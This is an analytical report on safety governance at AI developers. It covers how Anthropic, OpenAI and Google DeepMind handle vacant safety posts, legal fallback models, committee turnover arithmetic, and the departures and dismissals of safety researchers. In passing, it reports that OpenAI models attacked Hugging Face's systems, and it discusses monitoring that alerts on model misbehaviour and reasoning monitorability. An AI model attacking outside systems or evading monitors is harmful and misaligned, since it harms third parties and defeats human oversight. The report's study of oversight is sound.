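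The rule also needs to define absence. A resignation clearly vacates the post, but a holder who is ill or on a long flight still formally occupies it. In an emergency, even a few hours matter. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An alert at night is of little use unless someone awake has the authority to stop the model.

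### What AI developers have written down

Anthropic promises in version 3.4 of its policy to "maintain the position of RSO", which could mean either retaining the post in the policy or keeping it filled. The policy doesn't provide for a deputy or acting officer, and it doesn't limit how long the post can stay vacant.

If the RSO resigned on March 1 and a new model was ready for release on March 10, the chief executive might approve the model alone, reasoning that only one of the two approvers exists. Anthropic might instead hold the model until it found a new RSO. Or it might designate an employee as RSO on March 9, since nothing in the policy prevents this, even if the employee has never worked on a Risk Report. The RSO normally decides what unclear passages of the policy mean, so the resignation would also remove the person who should choose between these readings.

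If the post of Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) fell vacant, Anthropic would soon have to settle who acts in the role, because it must publish a Risk Report at least every six months. It would also struggle to add a fallback rule during the vacancy, since the chief executive and the RSO are supposed to propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Other parts of the same policy would work without an RSO. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can each deem a Risk Report significantly redacted, so the other three can still do so when there is no RSO. Staff can also report violations to someone other than the RSO. Anthropic has not named an alternative to the RSO for approving models.

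OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides a partial fallback. It gives the final decision to the chief executive "or a person designated by them", which covers a planned absence. The framework does not specify who decides if the chief executive leaves suddenly without designating anyone. OpenAI had three chief executives within a week in November 2023. After another sudden departure, the board would presumably appoint an interim chief executive, who would also gain the power to accept catastrophic risks.

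OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company's leadership make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). OpenAI included this rule to prevent a "filibuster", but it also works as a fallback, with no waiting period or time limit. In an emergency, OpenAI can ask SAG to fast-track its review of a report while SAG's chair coordinates an immediate response with the leadership. The framework does not provide for a vice-chair to do this if the chair is away.

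OpenAI's separate framework on legal compliance depends less on individuals. Seven posts and groups may propose changes to it, including the Head of Preparedness, so a vacancy in that post does not prevent an update. OpenAI also assigns response teams to investigate and contain safety incidents, without naming an officer who must be present.

The other large developers have published less about who fills in for an absent officer. Google DeepMind's framework names no posts or stand-ins. The February 2025 version of Microsoft's framework gave final decisions to executive officers "or their delegates" and did not restrict whom the officers could choose. Meta's earlier policy relied on a review by senior decision-makers, who could presumably meet without one member. In August 2025, xAI planned to assign a "risk owner" to each major danger and listed emergency steps, including a temporary shutdown,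 but it named no stand-in for an absent owner.

### OpenAI's interim head of safety

When Saachi Jain became OpenAI's interim head of safety systems in July 2026, press reports differed on what would happen to the post. The Next Web reported a search for a permanent replacement, but in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, Jackson Chen (2026) described Mia Glaese, an executive in charge of both research and safety, as the replacement for the role.

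On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety" in a statement to The Next Web. The spokesperson was responding to a report about the Preparedness team and may have left out "interim" for brevity. It is unclear whether OpenAI has made the appointment permanent.

An interim head who wants the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the people who will fill it. At OpenAI, this could affect the evidence more than the formal decision, in which Jain has no vote. A cautious interim head might describe a bad test result more gently or wait longer before asking for another test. There is no sign that Jain did either, and OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity less than two months after she took over.

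OpenAI has not announced an end date for Jain's interim appointment, which is a weakness even if Jain is doing the job well. Without one, OpenAI can keep an interim head as long as it likes, and outsiders cannot tell when the arrangement has gone on too long.

### Three legal models

Governments have faced the same problem in posts where a vacancy could be dangerous or give someone too much power. The US Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 is the most complete of the three models here. It covers most Senate-confirmed posts in federal agencies and applies when the officer dies, resigns or cannot do the job.

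1. The officer's "first assistant", usually the top deputy, automatically becomes the acting officer.
2. The president may instead choose an official whom the Senate has confirmed to another post, or a senior employee who worked at the agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy.
3. The acting officer may normally serve for 210 days from the start of the vacancy. An acting officer may also serve while the Senate considers a nominee.
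4. If nobody can lawfully act any longer, the post stands empty. Only the head of the agency may then carry out the duties that the law reserves for that officer.
5. If anyone else carries out such a duty, the act has "no force or effect", and the agency generally cannot rescue it by approving it later.

Congress wanted to stop presidents from using acting officers to avoid Senate confirmation. In 2019, the Trump administration created a new deputy post at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, gave it to Ken Cuccinelli and treated him as the first assistant, which made him acting director. In March 2020, a federal judge ruled the appointment unlawful and set aside two directives that had given asylum seekers less time to prepare for an interview.

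The law has a large gap. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that its restrictions apply only to duties an officer cannot delegate, and many duties can be delegated. While the post of director at the US Patent and Trademark Office was empty, the commissioner for patents had decided a request on the director's behalf without being acting director, and the court allowed it. An AI developer that copied this law would therefore have to state which duties the RSO may delegate. If model approval is one of them, the time limit would have little effect.

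In Britain, a regulator must approve people before they take important posts in finance, such as chief risk officer at a bank. Under the 12-week rule, a firm can appoint a stand-in without approval if the absence is temporary or reasonably unforeseen and the stand-in serves for less than 12 consecutive weeks.

A firm could exceed the time limit even if it applied on the first day, because the regulators had up to three months, or about 13 weeks, to decide on an application. In July 2025, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed giving firms 12 weeks to submit an application and letting the stand-in stay until the regulators decided on it. This would avoid a second disruption when a suitable stand-in had to step down, but an unapproved person could hold the post for longer.

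US aviation rules put more weight on notifying the regulator. A large airline must have qualified people in five management posts, including a director of safety, and must list their names in its manual. When one of them leaves or a post falls vacant, the airline has 10 days to notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The notice rule does not provide for an acting officer or set a deadline for finding a successor. But the airline must still have a qualified person in the post, so the FAA learns early that it may need to intervene.

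| | US federal agencies | UK finance, before the reform | US airlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The first assistant, or the president's choice from two groups | A person the firm chooses | No rule |
| Time limit | Normally 210 days | Less than 12 weeks | No rule |
| After the limit | Reserved duties go to the agency head, and other people's acts are void | The firm needs an approved person | No rule |
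| Outside notice | To Congress and its audit office | To the regulators when an approved manager leaves | To the FAA within 10 days |

OpenAI's change of head in 2026, which Wired reported on July 10, illustrates these time limits. If a vacancy had begun that day, an airline would have had to notify the FAA by July 20, a British bank would have needed approval for its stand-in by about October 2, and a US agency could normally have kept an acting officer until February 5, 2027.

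An AI developer could copy the airline rule most easily, because it would only have to publish or send a notice. The federal rule on void acts would be harder to apply. A judge can cancel a directive on asylum interviews, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But a developer can't recall copies of a model the public has downloaded, so voiding the approval would change very little.

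### Silicon Valley Bank's missing chief risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank had no permanent chief risk officer for about eight months, from when Laura Izurieta left the post in April 2022 until Kim Olson took over around the end of the year. The case shows why a long vacancy is worrying, but also how easy it is to blame one for too much.

Over those months the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by about four percentage points, and the bank's large holdings of long-term bonds lost value. The bank failed on March 10, 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. Olson had been in the post for only about ten weeks, too little time to fix problems that had built up over years.

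In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of the bank. It blamed the bank's board and managers for failing to manage basic risks, and its own supervisors for missing the extent of the problems and not making the bank fix them quickly enough. It also concluded that looser rules and a change in supervisory policy had made supervision less effective. The Federal Reserve did not name the vacancy as a cause in any of these four main conclusions.

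The bank's history, as described in the review, also makes it unlikely that the vacancy was the main cause. The bank had broken its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and Izurieta was chief risk officer for most of that time. In May 2022, a month into the vacancy, supervisors criticized the board's oversight, the risk-management program and internal audit, and weaknesses that broad had almost certainly begun earlier.

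The vacancy may still have made matters worse. In April 2022, the bank changed its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which made its interest-rate risk look smaller without reducing it. A strong chief risk officer should have challenged that change. Izurieta left the post the same month, so it is hard to tell whether the bank had no chief risk officer to challenge the change or had one who failed to stop it.

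The board's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from 7 the year before, perhaps to make up for the missing officer. But there was still no full-time executive to press the treasury staff between meetings.

An AI developer should therefore be wary of assuming it is safe because the post is filled. The eight-month gap matters for the narrower reason that, in that time, a company has to make many decisions it would normally put to the missing officer.

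### How many decisions fall in a gap

The expected number of decisions in a gap is the rate of decisions multiplied by the length of the gap. If a developer has to decide on a model once every six weeks, it should expect to make about six decisions without the holder during an eight-month gap, which is about 35 weeks.

The next table applies the same rate to the time limits in the three laws. The last column assumes that decisions arrive at random at a steady average rate, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*n*), where *n* is the expected number.

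| Length of gap | Expected decisions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.24 | 21% |
| 12 weeks | 2 | 86% |
| 210 days | 5 | More than 99% |
| Eight months | 5.8 | More than 99% |

A company can't count on getting through a vacancy of 12 weeks or more without facing a decision. The real risk may be lower than these figures indicate, because a considerate holder can leave just after a major launch, when the next decision is months away. It may also be higher, because a holder who resigns in protest over a model will probably leave just before a major launch, and because developers are releasing models more often. A developer that decided every three weeks would face twice as many decisions in the same gap.

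An acting officer could safely make some easy decisions, such as approving a small update to a model that the holder had already reviewed. A fallback rule matters most for a decision where the holder might have refused approval, and nobody can know in advance when such a decision will come up.

### Stop the release or ask the chief executive?

A developer without an acting officer needs a default for decisions that require the post holder's approval. It can delay a release until the post is filled or pass the decision to the chief executive.

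Under a rule of "no approval, no release", a vacancy cannot weaken the safeguard on releases, but it can cause long delays. A model that becomes ready at a random point in an eight-month gap waits about four months on average. With 5.8 decisions in the gap, the waits add up to about 100 weeks. In a 12-week gap, the developer would expect two decisions, each waiting six weeks on average, for a total of 12 weeks. The eight-month gap is about three times as long but causes more than eight times as much delay, because more models wait and each waits longer on average.

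Delay can also reduce safety. If the new model resists misuse better than the one already on sale, customers keep using the more dangerous model while they wait. A developer could exempt updates that only add protections, but someone would have to decide which updates qualify.

The rule would also let a departing RSO stop every release by resigning. OpenAI rejected this kind of power when it barred SAG from filibustering. In practice, a company under pressure would probably appoint a new RSO within days, and it might choose someone it expected to approve the waiting model.

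Passing the decision to the chief executive avoids the delay but removes the independent check. Suppose the missing RSO would have refused one in ten of the models that the chief executive would approve. Over the eight-month gap, the developer should expect an average of 0.58 releases that the RSO would have stopped, with about a 44 percent chance of at least one. Some of those refusals might have been mistaken, but if even one was right, releasing that model could do far more harm than delaying it.

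The choice of default also affects how long the post stays empty, because it changes the chief executive's incentive to fill it. If releases stop, every week without an RSO costs the company money. If the decision passes up, the chief executive has more power while the post is empty, and the search can easily slip behind other work. The simple arithmetic above therefore probably understates the risk of passing decisions up.

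US law also passes some duties up to the head of an agency when nobody can lawfully serve as acting officer. But the agency head normally needs the Senate's approval too and, unlike an AI developer's chief executive, does not have to sell what the agency approves. At Anthropic, the chief executive is already one of the two approvers, so passing the RSO's decision up would leave one person making both parts of a joint decision.

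When the post is vacant, Anthropic could pass the officer's authority to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) instead of the chief executive. They already have to approve some Risk Reports, so this would not need a new procedure. They would be slower than a chief executive and know less about the tests, but they could still refuse approval. For a short vacancy, a deputy who already knew the models would be quicker and probably better informed, as long as the chief executive could not replace the deputy for refusing.

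A person on duty needs the power to pause a running model immediately, even if only the post holder or an acting officer may start it again. If a model attacks an outside system during a test, a "no approval, no action" rule would leave it running until the company found the right officer. Passing the decision up to the chief executive could also take too long, for example if the chief executive was on a plane.

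## Committees in place of single officers

A committee can keep working when one member leaves, so it should need an acting officer much less often than a single-person post does. The main example is Google DeepMind, which has several safety committees and no known counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

### Google's committees

Two of the committees in the table deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Only the Launch Review forum has a stated power of approval.

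| Body | What it considers | What it can do | Who leads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations | Evaluate them and advise the teams | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, as co-chairs |
| AGI Safety Council | Extreme risks from future, more powerful AI | Recommend safety measures | Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind |
| Launch Review forum | New models | Approve releases | Not public |
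| AGI Futures Council | Long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | Make recommendations to the board and management | Not public |

According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the Responsibility and Safety Council judges DeepMind's work against Google's AI Principles, a public statement of how Google intends to develop AI. It also monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments (Google DeepMind, 2025). The AGI Safety Council works closely with this council. The AGI Futures Council is more senior. Its members come from Google's senior management and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026).

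Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework (2025) listed three committees that might review and approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous level of ability: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. Version 3.1, from April 2026, names none of them and refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

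This function must find the remaining risk acceptable before DeepMind releases a model that has reached one of the framework's risk thresholds. For the most serious thresholds, it also reviews a written argument that the safeguards are good enough, called a safety case, and any important changes made to it later. It can let DeepMind give a new model to a small group of trusted testers before the usual assessment of dangerous abilities. DeepMind must also get its approval for some risky uses of models inside Google, such as automating AI research.

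The word "function" could mean a committee, several committees or a single executive. For releases, the function appears to be the Launch Review forum, but it is unclear whether the forum also decides on internal uses, which involve no launch.

Google has not published a membership list, a quorum (the minimum number of members needed for a decision), a term of office or a rule for filling empty seats for any of the four bodies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many members any of them could lose and still function.

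### What changed in 2026

Ibrahim co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council while she was DeepMind's chief operating officer. She also ran policy, communications and personnel in that job, according to the World Economic Forum's *Lila Ibrahim*. She became chief AI readiness officer earlier this year (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana*). It is not public whether she kept her council seat. Google DeepMind's description of the council doesn't settle this because it gives her old title.

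On August 5, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, stepped back from daily leadership. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, now runs DeepMind and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google did not appoint a new chief executive for DeepMind.

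Later that month, the press reported that Google would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs organization in early September. The move would bring the team closer to Google's lobbying and public policy work, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Staff feared that the team would lose access and independence and become worse at detecting threats, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. King is vice president of responsibility, so this may well be her team. If so, a co-chair of the council that reviews DeepMind's projects would no longer work at DeepMind.

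Reviewers outside DeepMind can object more freely because its head does not decide their promotions. But the staff's concern about access is serious, since reviewers in another department may learn about a model later. Their new superiors also have their own reasons to prefer good news about Google's models. In 2024, Google itself moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*.

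Public documents do not show whether the review process changed along with the people. Version 3.1 of the framework came out after Ibrahim's promotion but before the changes of August and September. It names no post or committee, so none of these changes required Google to revise it, and replacing every council member would not either.

### OpenAI's advisory committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional group of the company's leaders, only advises the chief executive on releases.

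If a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) leaves, the others can still tell the chief executive which risks they accepted last time and why. But the chief executive makes the decision, so SAG can't keep decisions as strict if a successor gets the same advice and is willing to accept more risk.

Google's Launch Review forum could preserve both, since the approval belongs to the forum. That depends on how the forum reaches a decision, which Google has not published. One new member makes little difference if the members vote, but if the chair decides after hearing the others, the forum is advising one person, much as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) does.

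The members of SAG also hold other leadership jobs. Some may run departments that want the model released, so a committee can have the same dual-role problem as a single officer. A mixed membership at least makes it less likely that everyone wants the same outcome.

### Why a committee should withstand departures

An example with invented figures shows how much a committee can help. Each member of a seven-person committee has a 20 percent chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. The committee needs four members to make a decision, and the company appoints no replacements during the year.

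A single officer with the same chance of leaving would empty the post with a probability of 20 percent. The committee stops working only if at least four of the seven leave. The chance that exactly *k* members leave is

C(7, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(7 − *k*),

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from seven. For four departures, this is 35 × 0.0016 × 0.512, or 2.9 percent. Adding the chances of five, six and seven departures brings the total to 3.3 percent, about a sixth of the single officer's risk.

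The committee still has a 79 percent chance of losing at least one member during the year, but if one leaves, six people remain who can make the next decision.

If the company never fills the empty seats, this advantage nearly disappears within three years. After two years, the committee has a 22 percent chance of having fallen below four members, against a 36 percent chance that the single officer has left. After three years, the figures are 47 and 49 percent. A committee can wait longer for a replacement than a single-person post can, but it also needs a rule for replacing members.

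If the company does fill the seats, the committee also retains knowledge of its past decisions. The chance that all seven current members will have left in three years is less than 1 percent, so somebody will almost certainly remember why the committee approved an earlier model. New members can ask that person about things nobody wrote down.

A vote also limits the effect of any one person's convictions. Suppose outside testers try 500 times to get weapons advice from a model, and each of seven committee members has a private limit on how many successes to accept. The limits are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and the committee approves a model if at least four members do, so it will accept up to 3 successes. If the strictest member leaves and the successor would tolerate 10, the committee's limit rises only to 4. If the same two people had served in turn as the sole officer, the limit would have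 risen from 1 to 10.

The same arithmetic can work against safety, because it preserves a committee's existing standard even when that standard is poor. A company that appoints one very cautious person to a lenient committee will hardly change the committee's decisions.

### When departures come together

The figure of 3.3 percent depends on members leaving independently. In practice, colleagues often leave for the same reason or with each other.

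Suppose each member has a 65 percent chance of leaving in a crisis year, which happens one year in ten, and a 15 percent chance in any other year. Each member's average risk is still 20 percent a year, but the committee's risk of falling below four members rises to 9 percent. Nearly all of that risk comes from the crisis years, when the company is probably making its hardest decisions.

Google had such a year in 2026. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left to form a startup with three senior AI colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Several employees also said publicly that they had resigned over an April agreement that lets the US military use Google's technology. It is not public whether any of these people served on a safety committee. But if Dean and his three colleagues had sat on the seven-member committee in the illustration, their joint departure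 would have left it with three members, one short of its quorum.

Similarly, in July, Heidecke, Agarwal and Achiam all left OpenAI or announced that they would. A dispute over safety is especially likely to cause several departures at once, since the people who care most about the issue may all resign over it.

### When the committee depends on its chair

A committee with enough members may still be unable to act if its chair has left. The chair often sets the agenda, calls the meetings and tells management what the members think. If the seven-member committee can't decide anything without its chair, its risk of failing within a year is slightly higher than a single officer's.

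| Arrangement | Chance of being unable to act within a year |
|---|---|
| Single officer | 20% |
| Seven members who leave independently | 3% |
| Seven members, with a crisis one year in ten | 9% |
| Seven members who leave independently but cannot act without the chair | 21% |

The last figure is above 20 percent because the chair may stay while too many of the others leave. A deputy chair with full powers would remove most of this risk. The Responsibility and Safety Council's two co-chairs could provide the same protection if either can act alone. If their departures are independent, the chance of losing both in a year is 4 percent. That assumption is doubtful here too, because Ibrahim changed jobs early in 2026 and the September reorganization may have changed King's job.

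An earlier Google team did not stay together after its leader left, even though it had about 30 people. Jen Gennai founded and led the group, known as RESIN, which reviewed the company's AI projects. She left that role suddenly in early 2024. The same month, Google moved 90 percent of the staff to its trust and safety department, which is also part of global affairs, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Nobody appears to have lost their job, and Google may have planned the split before Gennai left.

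The essential person may also be someone other than the chair. Google DeepMind's *AGI Safety Manager*, a job advertisement, lists managing the operation of the AGI Safety Council as a core duty. Whoever does this probably knows which recommendations the council has made and whether anyone carried them out. If this person resigned, the council could lose much of this knowledge, even if Legg and every other member stayed.

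### When every member has the same boss

The turnover calculation counts people, so it does not show when a committee keeps all its members but loses its independence. If seven members report to one executive, that executive influences all seven careers. A new executive who values speed more than the last one did can change how the whole committee votes without replacing anyone.

This is a reasonable worry at DeepMind. When Kavukcuoglu took charge in August, the company's Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind schedule, Axios reported, and rivals had released stronger models. If most members of the Launch Review forum work under him, they had to judge models for a new superior who had strong reason to want them launched quickly. There is no evidence that he pressured anyone, and without a membership list an outsider cannot tell how many members he could have pressured.

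The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) come from different departments. This protects them from any single department head, but not from the chief executive, who controls their appointments and receives their advice.

A committee needs some members whose careers the decision-maker does not control. They could come from another part of the company or from outside it. Google's AGI Futures Council includes Alphabet directors, who do not report to the head of DeepMind, but the council only makes recommendations on long-term questions.

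### When nobody is responsible

A committee can review a model less carefully than a single officer would, because each member can assume that a colleague with more expertise has read the difficult part of the report. An officer who must approve the model alone knows that nobody else will catch a mistake.

Suppose a single officer has a 90 percent chance of carefully reading an appendix that reveals a serious flaw. Each member of a seven-person committee relies on the others and has only a 25 percent chance of reading it. The chance that no member reads it is 0.75^7, or 13 percent, so the committee is more likely to miss the flaw than the officer, who has a 10 percent chance of missing it. If each member had a 50 percent chance of reading it, the committee would miss the flaw less than 1 percent of the time. The benefit of having more people therefore depends on how responsible each one still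 feels.

A committee is also harder to hold to account afterwards. Anthropic's policy identifies two approvers, whereas Google can attribute a bad decision to a governance function or a forum. Google DeepMind writes that responsibilities for assessing and reducing risk are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but it has not published who has which responsibility, so even if members know their duties, the public cannot check whether they carried them out.

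Companies could use committees to keep a record of disagreement. A minority can put its objections in writing, and those objections stay on file after the members who wrote them have left. A new member who reads that two members opposed an earlier release, and why, learns more than one who reads only that the committee approved it.

### The council Google ended after nine days

A company can dissolve a committee even if the committee could survive every resignation. On March 26, 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders to advise it on ethical questions about AI, such as the use of facial recognition. They included academics, a former senior US diplomat and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

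One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. On April 4, Google ended the council before it had met.

Google closed this council because it decided that the council could not work as intended, not because of turnover. The council had lost one of its eight members and would still have had six if Google had removed James, and Google could have replaced both. The members had no way to appeal, because the council existed only by Google's decision.

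Adding members to a committee does not protect it from abolition, which removes every member at once. If there is also a 5 percent chance each year that the company will abolish the seven-person committee in the illustration, the committee's total risk rises from about 3 percent to about 8 percent, and most of that risk comes from abolition rather than departures.

Unlike DeepMind's present committees, the 2019 council was made up of outsiders, had no part in approving releases, and began with a public controversy. DeepMind needs its models reviewed before launch, so it is much less likely to abolish the Launch Review forum in a week. The AGI Safety Council is more at risk of being abolished, because it only makes recommendations.

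Google's decision in 2019 was at least visible, because the company had announced the council and named its members. OpenAI would have to revise a public document to abolish SAG. But Google could dissolve the AGI Safety Council, or merge it into another body, without changing version 3.1 of its framework.

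## The informal influence of individual safety advocates

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the testing organization that investigated how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. The Preparedness Framework gave neither of them a vote on releases, but both affected what decision-makers and the public knew about the company's models. By October 3, 2026, OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and Robinson had resigned. Neither had held an oversight post, so the framework did not require OpenAI to replace them.

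### How people without a vote change decisions

Informal influence is the ability to change a decision without a formal right to do so. At OpenAI, much of it depends on being trusted by the chief executive, who can release a model without the agreement of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). A trusted adviser can raise a doubt weeks before SAG sees a report, which may be enough to move a launch date. The chief executive can also stop listening to the adviser without any change to public documents.

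A safety advocate's technical reputation influences engineers as well as executives. Paul Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of its foundation. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits him with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Engineers who use a method every day have good reason to take its inventor's doubts seriously, whatever position the inventor holds.

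A team leader with staff and computing power can investigate a problem without first persuading anyone. If the leader suspects a model hides its intentions, the team can run an experiment that week and bring the result to the next meeting. But the company's executives grant these resources and can take them back.

A threat to resign works only if the company believes it and would be hurt by losing the person. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and they largely got their way. But they were defending Sam Altman, not a safety decision, and a company can replace one researcher much more easily than 700. Resigning in protest can also be expensive. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of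 his family's net worth. The next month, after press reports about such agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares.

An advocate with contacts outside the company can consult experts whose pay does not depend on a launch. Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed along with Korbak, was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI. At OpenAI he worked on commitments between companies to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can detect misbehavior by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in an October 2026 open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Balesni discussed this work with directors and top executives.

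Jasmine Wang, the third researcher OpenAI dismissed, also had influence through an idea. The letter credits Wang with coining the term "pacing", and 394 OpenAI employees then endorsed it by signing a petition called Pacing the Frontier. OpenAI used the word in the title of its August post on slowing work on Astra.

### Weber's two kinds of authority

The German sociologist Max Weber asked why people obey, and his answer helps explain what happens to such influence when its owner leaves. In *Economy and Society*, which appeared in 1922, after his death, he described legal authority, in which people obey an official because rules give the office a right to command. The official's power ends at the limits of the office and passes to the next official. In charismatic authority, by contrast, people follow a leader because they believe that this particular person has extraordinary qualities. (Weber's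 third type, authority based on tradition, matters less in companies as young as these.)

Weber considered charismatic authority unstable because leaders have to keep proving themselves and lose followers if they stop succeeding. When the leader dies or leaves, the followers usually want the cause to continue, and often earn their living from it. They may search for someone with the same qualities, as Tibetan monks search for a new Dalai Lama. The old leader may name a successor, or the leader's staff may choose one. Charisma can also become attached to an office, as when ordination gives a priest authority that doesn't depend on the priest's character. Weber called this process routinization, and if it fails, the authority disappears with the leader.

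A good safety researcher's standing usually rests on expertise and a record of being right more than on charisma, and Weber meant his types as pure cases that seldom occur alone. His account still suggests two things to check at OpenAI. One is whether advocates lost influence after losing a dispute, even before they left. The other is whether anyone had turned that influence into a post, a rule or a budget that a successor could claim.

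Christiano had a reputation in the field long before he was appointed to the foundation's board in September 2026, and the appointment added a formal vote. His seat is a partial example of routinization because the next director to fill it will get the vote without his reputation.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement for this work over those four years.

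Few safety teams have started with more influence than OpenAI's Superalignment team. Sutskever sat on the company's board and had helped invent the methods it was built on, and the team soon had about 20 people. However, OpenAI's pledge of computing power to the team was weaker than it sounded. The company made the pledge in an announcement, published no schedule for it, and named nobody who could enforce it.

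Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would then owe the team 20 units over four years, or an average of 5 a year. If it delivered only 2 in the first year, it could still say the rest would come later, and the team could not prove a breach until 2027. If OpenAI's total meanwhile grew to 400 units, the full 20 would be only 5 percent of it.

In November 2023, Sutskever joined the directors who dismissed Altman. Within days he publicly regretted it and signed the employees' letter demanding that the board resign. He lost his board seat when Altman returned, though he remained chief scientist in name until he left the company in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week. Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over its priorities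 until they reached a "breaking point". Lawfare quotes him as writing that his team had spent recent months "struggling for compute".

Fortune reported later that month that OpenAI had never kept the pledge. About half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team told the magazine that executives had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and that its computing budget had never come close to 20 percent. Because the pledge had no schedule, it is hard to say how much computing power OpenAI should have provided by then. Still, the sources' account agrees with what Leike said under his own name. In his reply to Leike, Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and promised to do it.

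OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into the wider research organization. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work but left for Anthropic in August. The same month, Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Kokotajlo, who knew the staff involved but was by then a critic of the company, that only about 16 of some 30 staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very capable AI were still at OpenAI.

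This case fits Weber's account of failed routinization fairly well. Sutskever lost a fight six months before he left, and after that the team had no member on the board. Schulman, a co-founder, succeeded Leike, so OpenAI still had someone of high standing to put in charge. But the company had never turned the 20 percent into a budget that he could claim as a right.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

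The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later identified as Korbak, Wang and Balesni. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). They allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

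The three answered on October 8 with their open letter, which they addressed to the board-level Safety and Security Committee (SSC), to SAG, and to the Mission Advisory Council, a third body that they describe as having oversight responsibility for safety. Each gave a different account:

- Korbak worked with METR on an investigation without precedent, while OpenAI was still writing the rules for it. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR.
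- Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them, and checked with his managers throughout.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. Wang asked for the access to end, but the IT department failed to remove it. After opening a sensitive message by accident, Wang told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and pointed out that the story had damaged their own work. They had heard rumors about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised the matter with them.

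OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It also sent staff an internal memo, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

OpenAI's position is reasonable in principle. Safety researchers see some of a company's most dangerous information, including how its models break into other systems, so a company can't let each of them decide what to share. The letter also confirms that Wang opened the message and that Korbak and Balesni were in close contact with outsiders. The two sides disagree about whether any of this broke a rule. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets or risking a lawsuit.

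OpenAI has not disclosed which information the researchers shared or which rule they broke. If Korbak was following rules that his managers were still drafting, dismissing him was harsh. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The timing gives outsiders a reason to take that seriously, since two of the three had investigated OpenAI's worst known safety failure. However, the public evidence does not establish either misconduct or retaliation.

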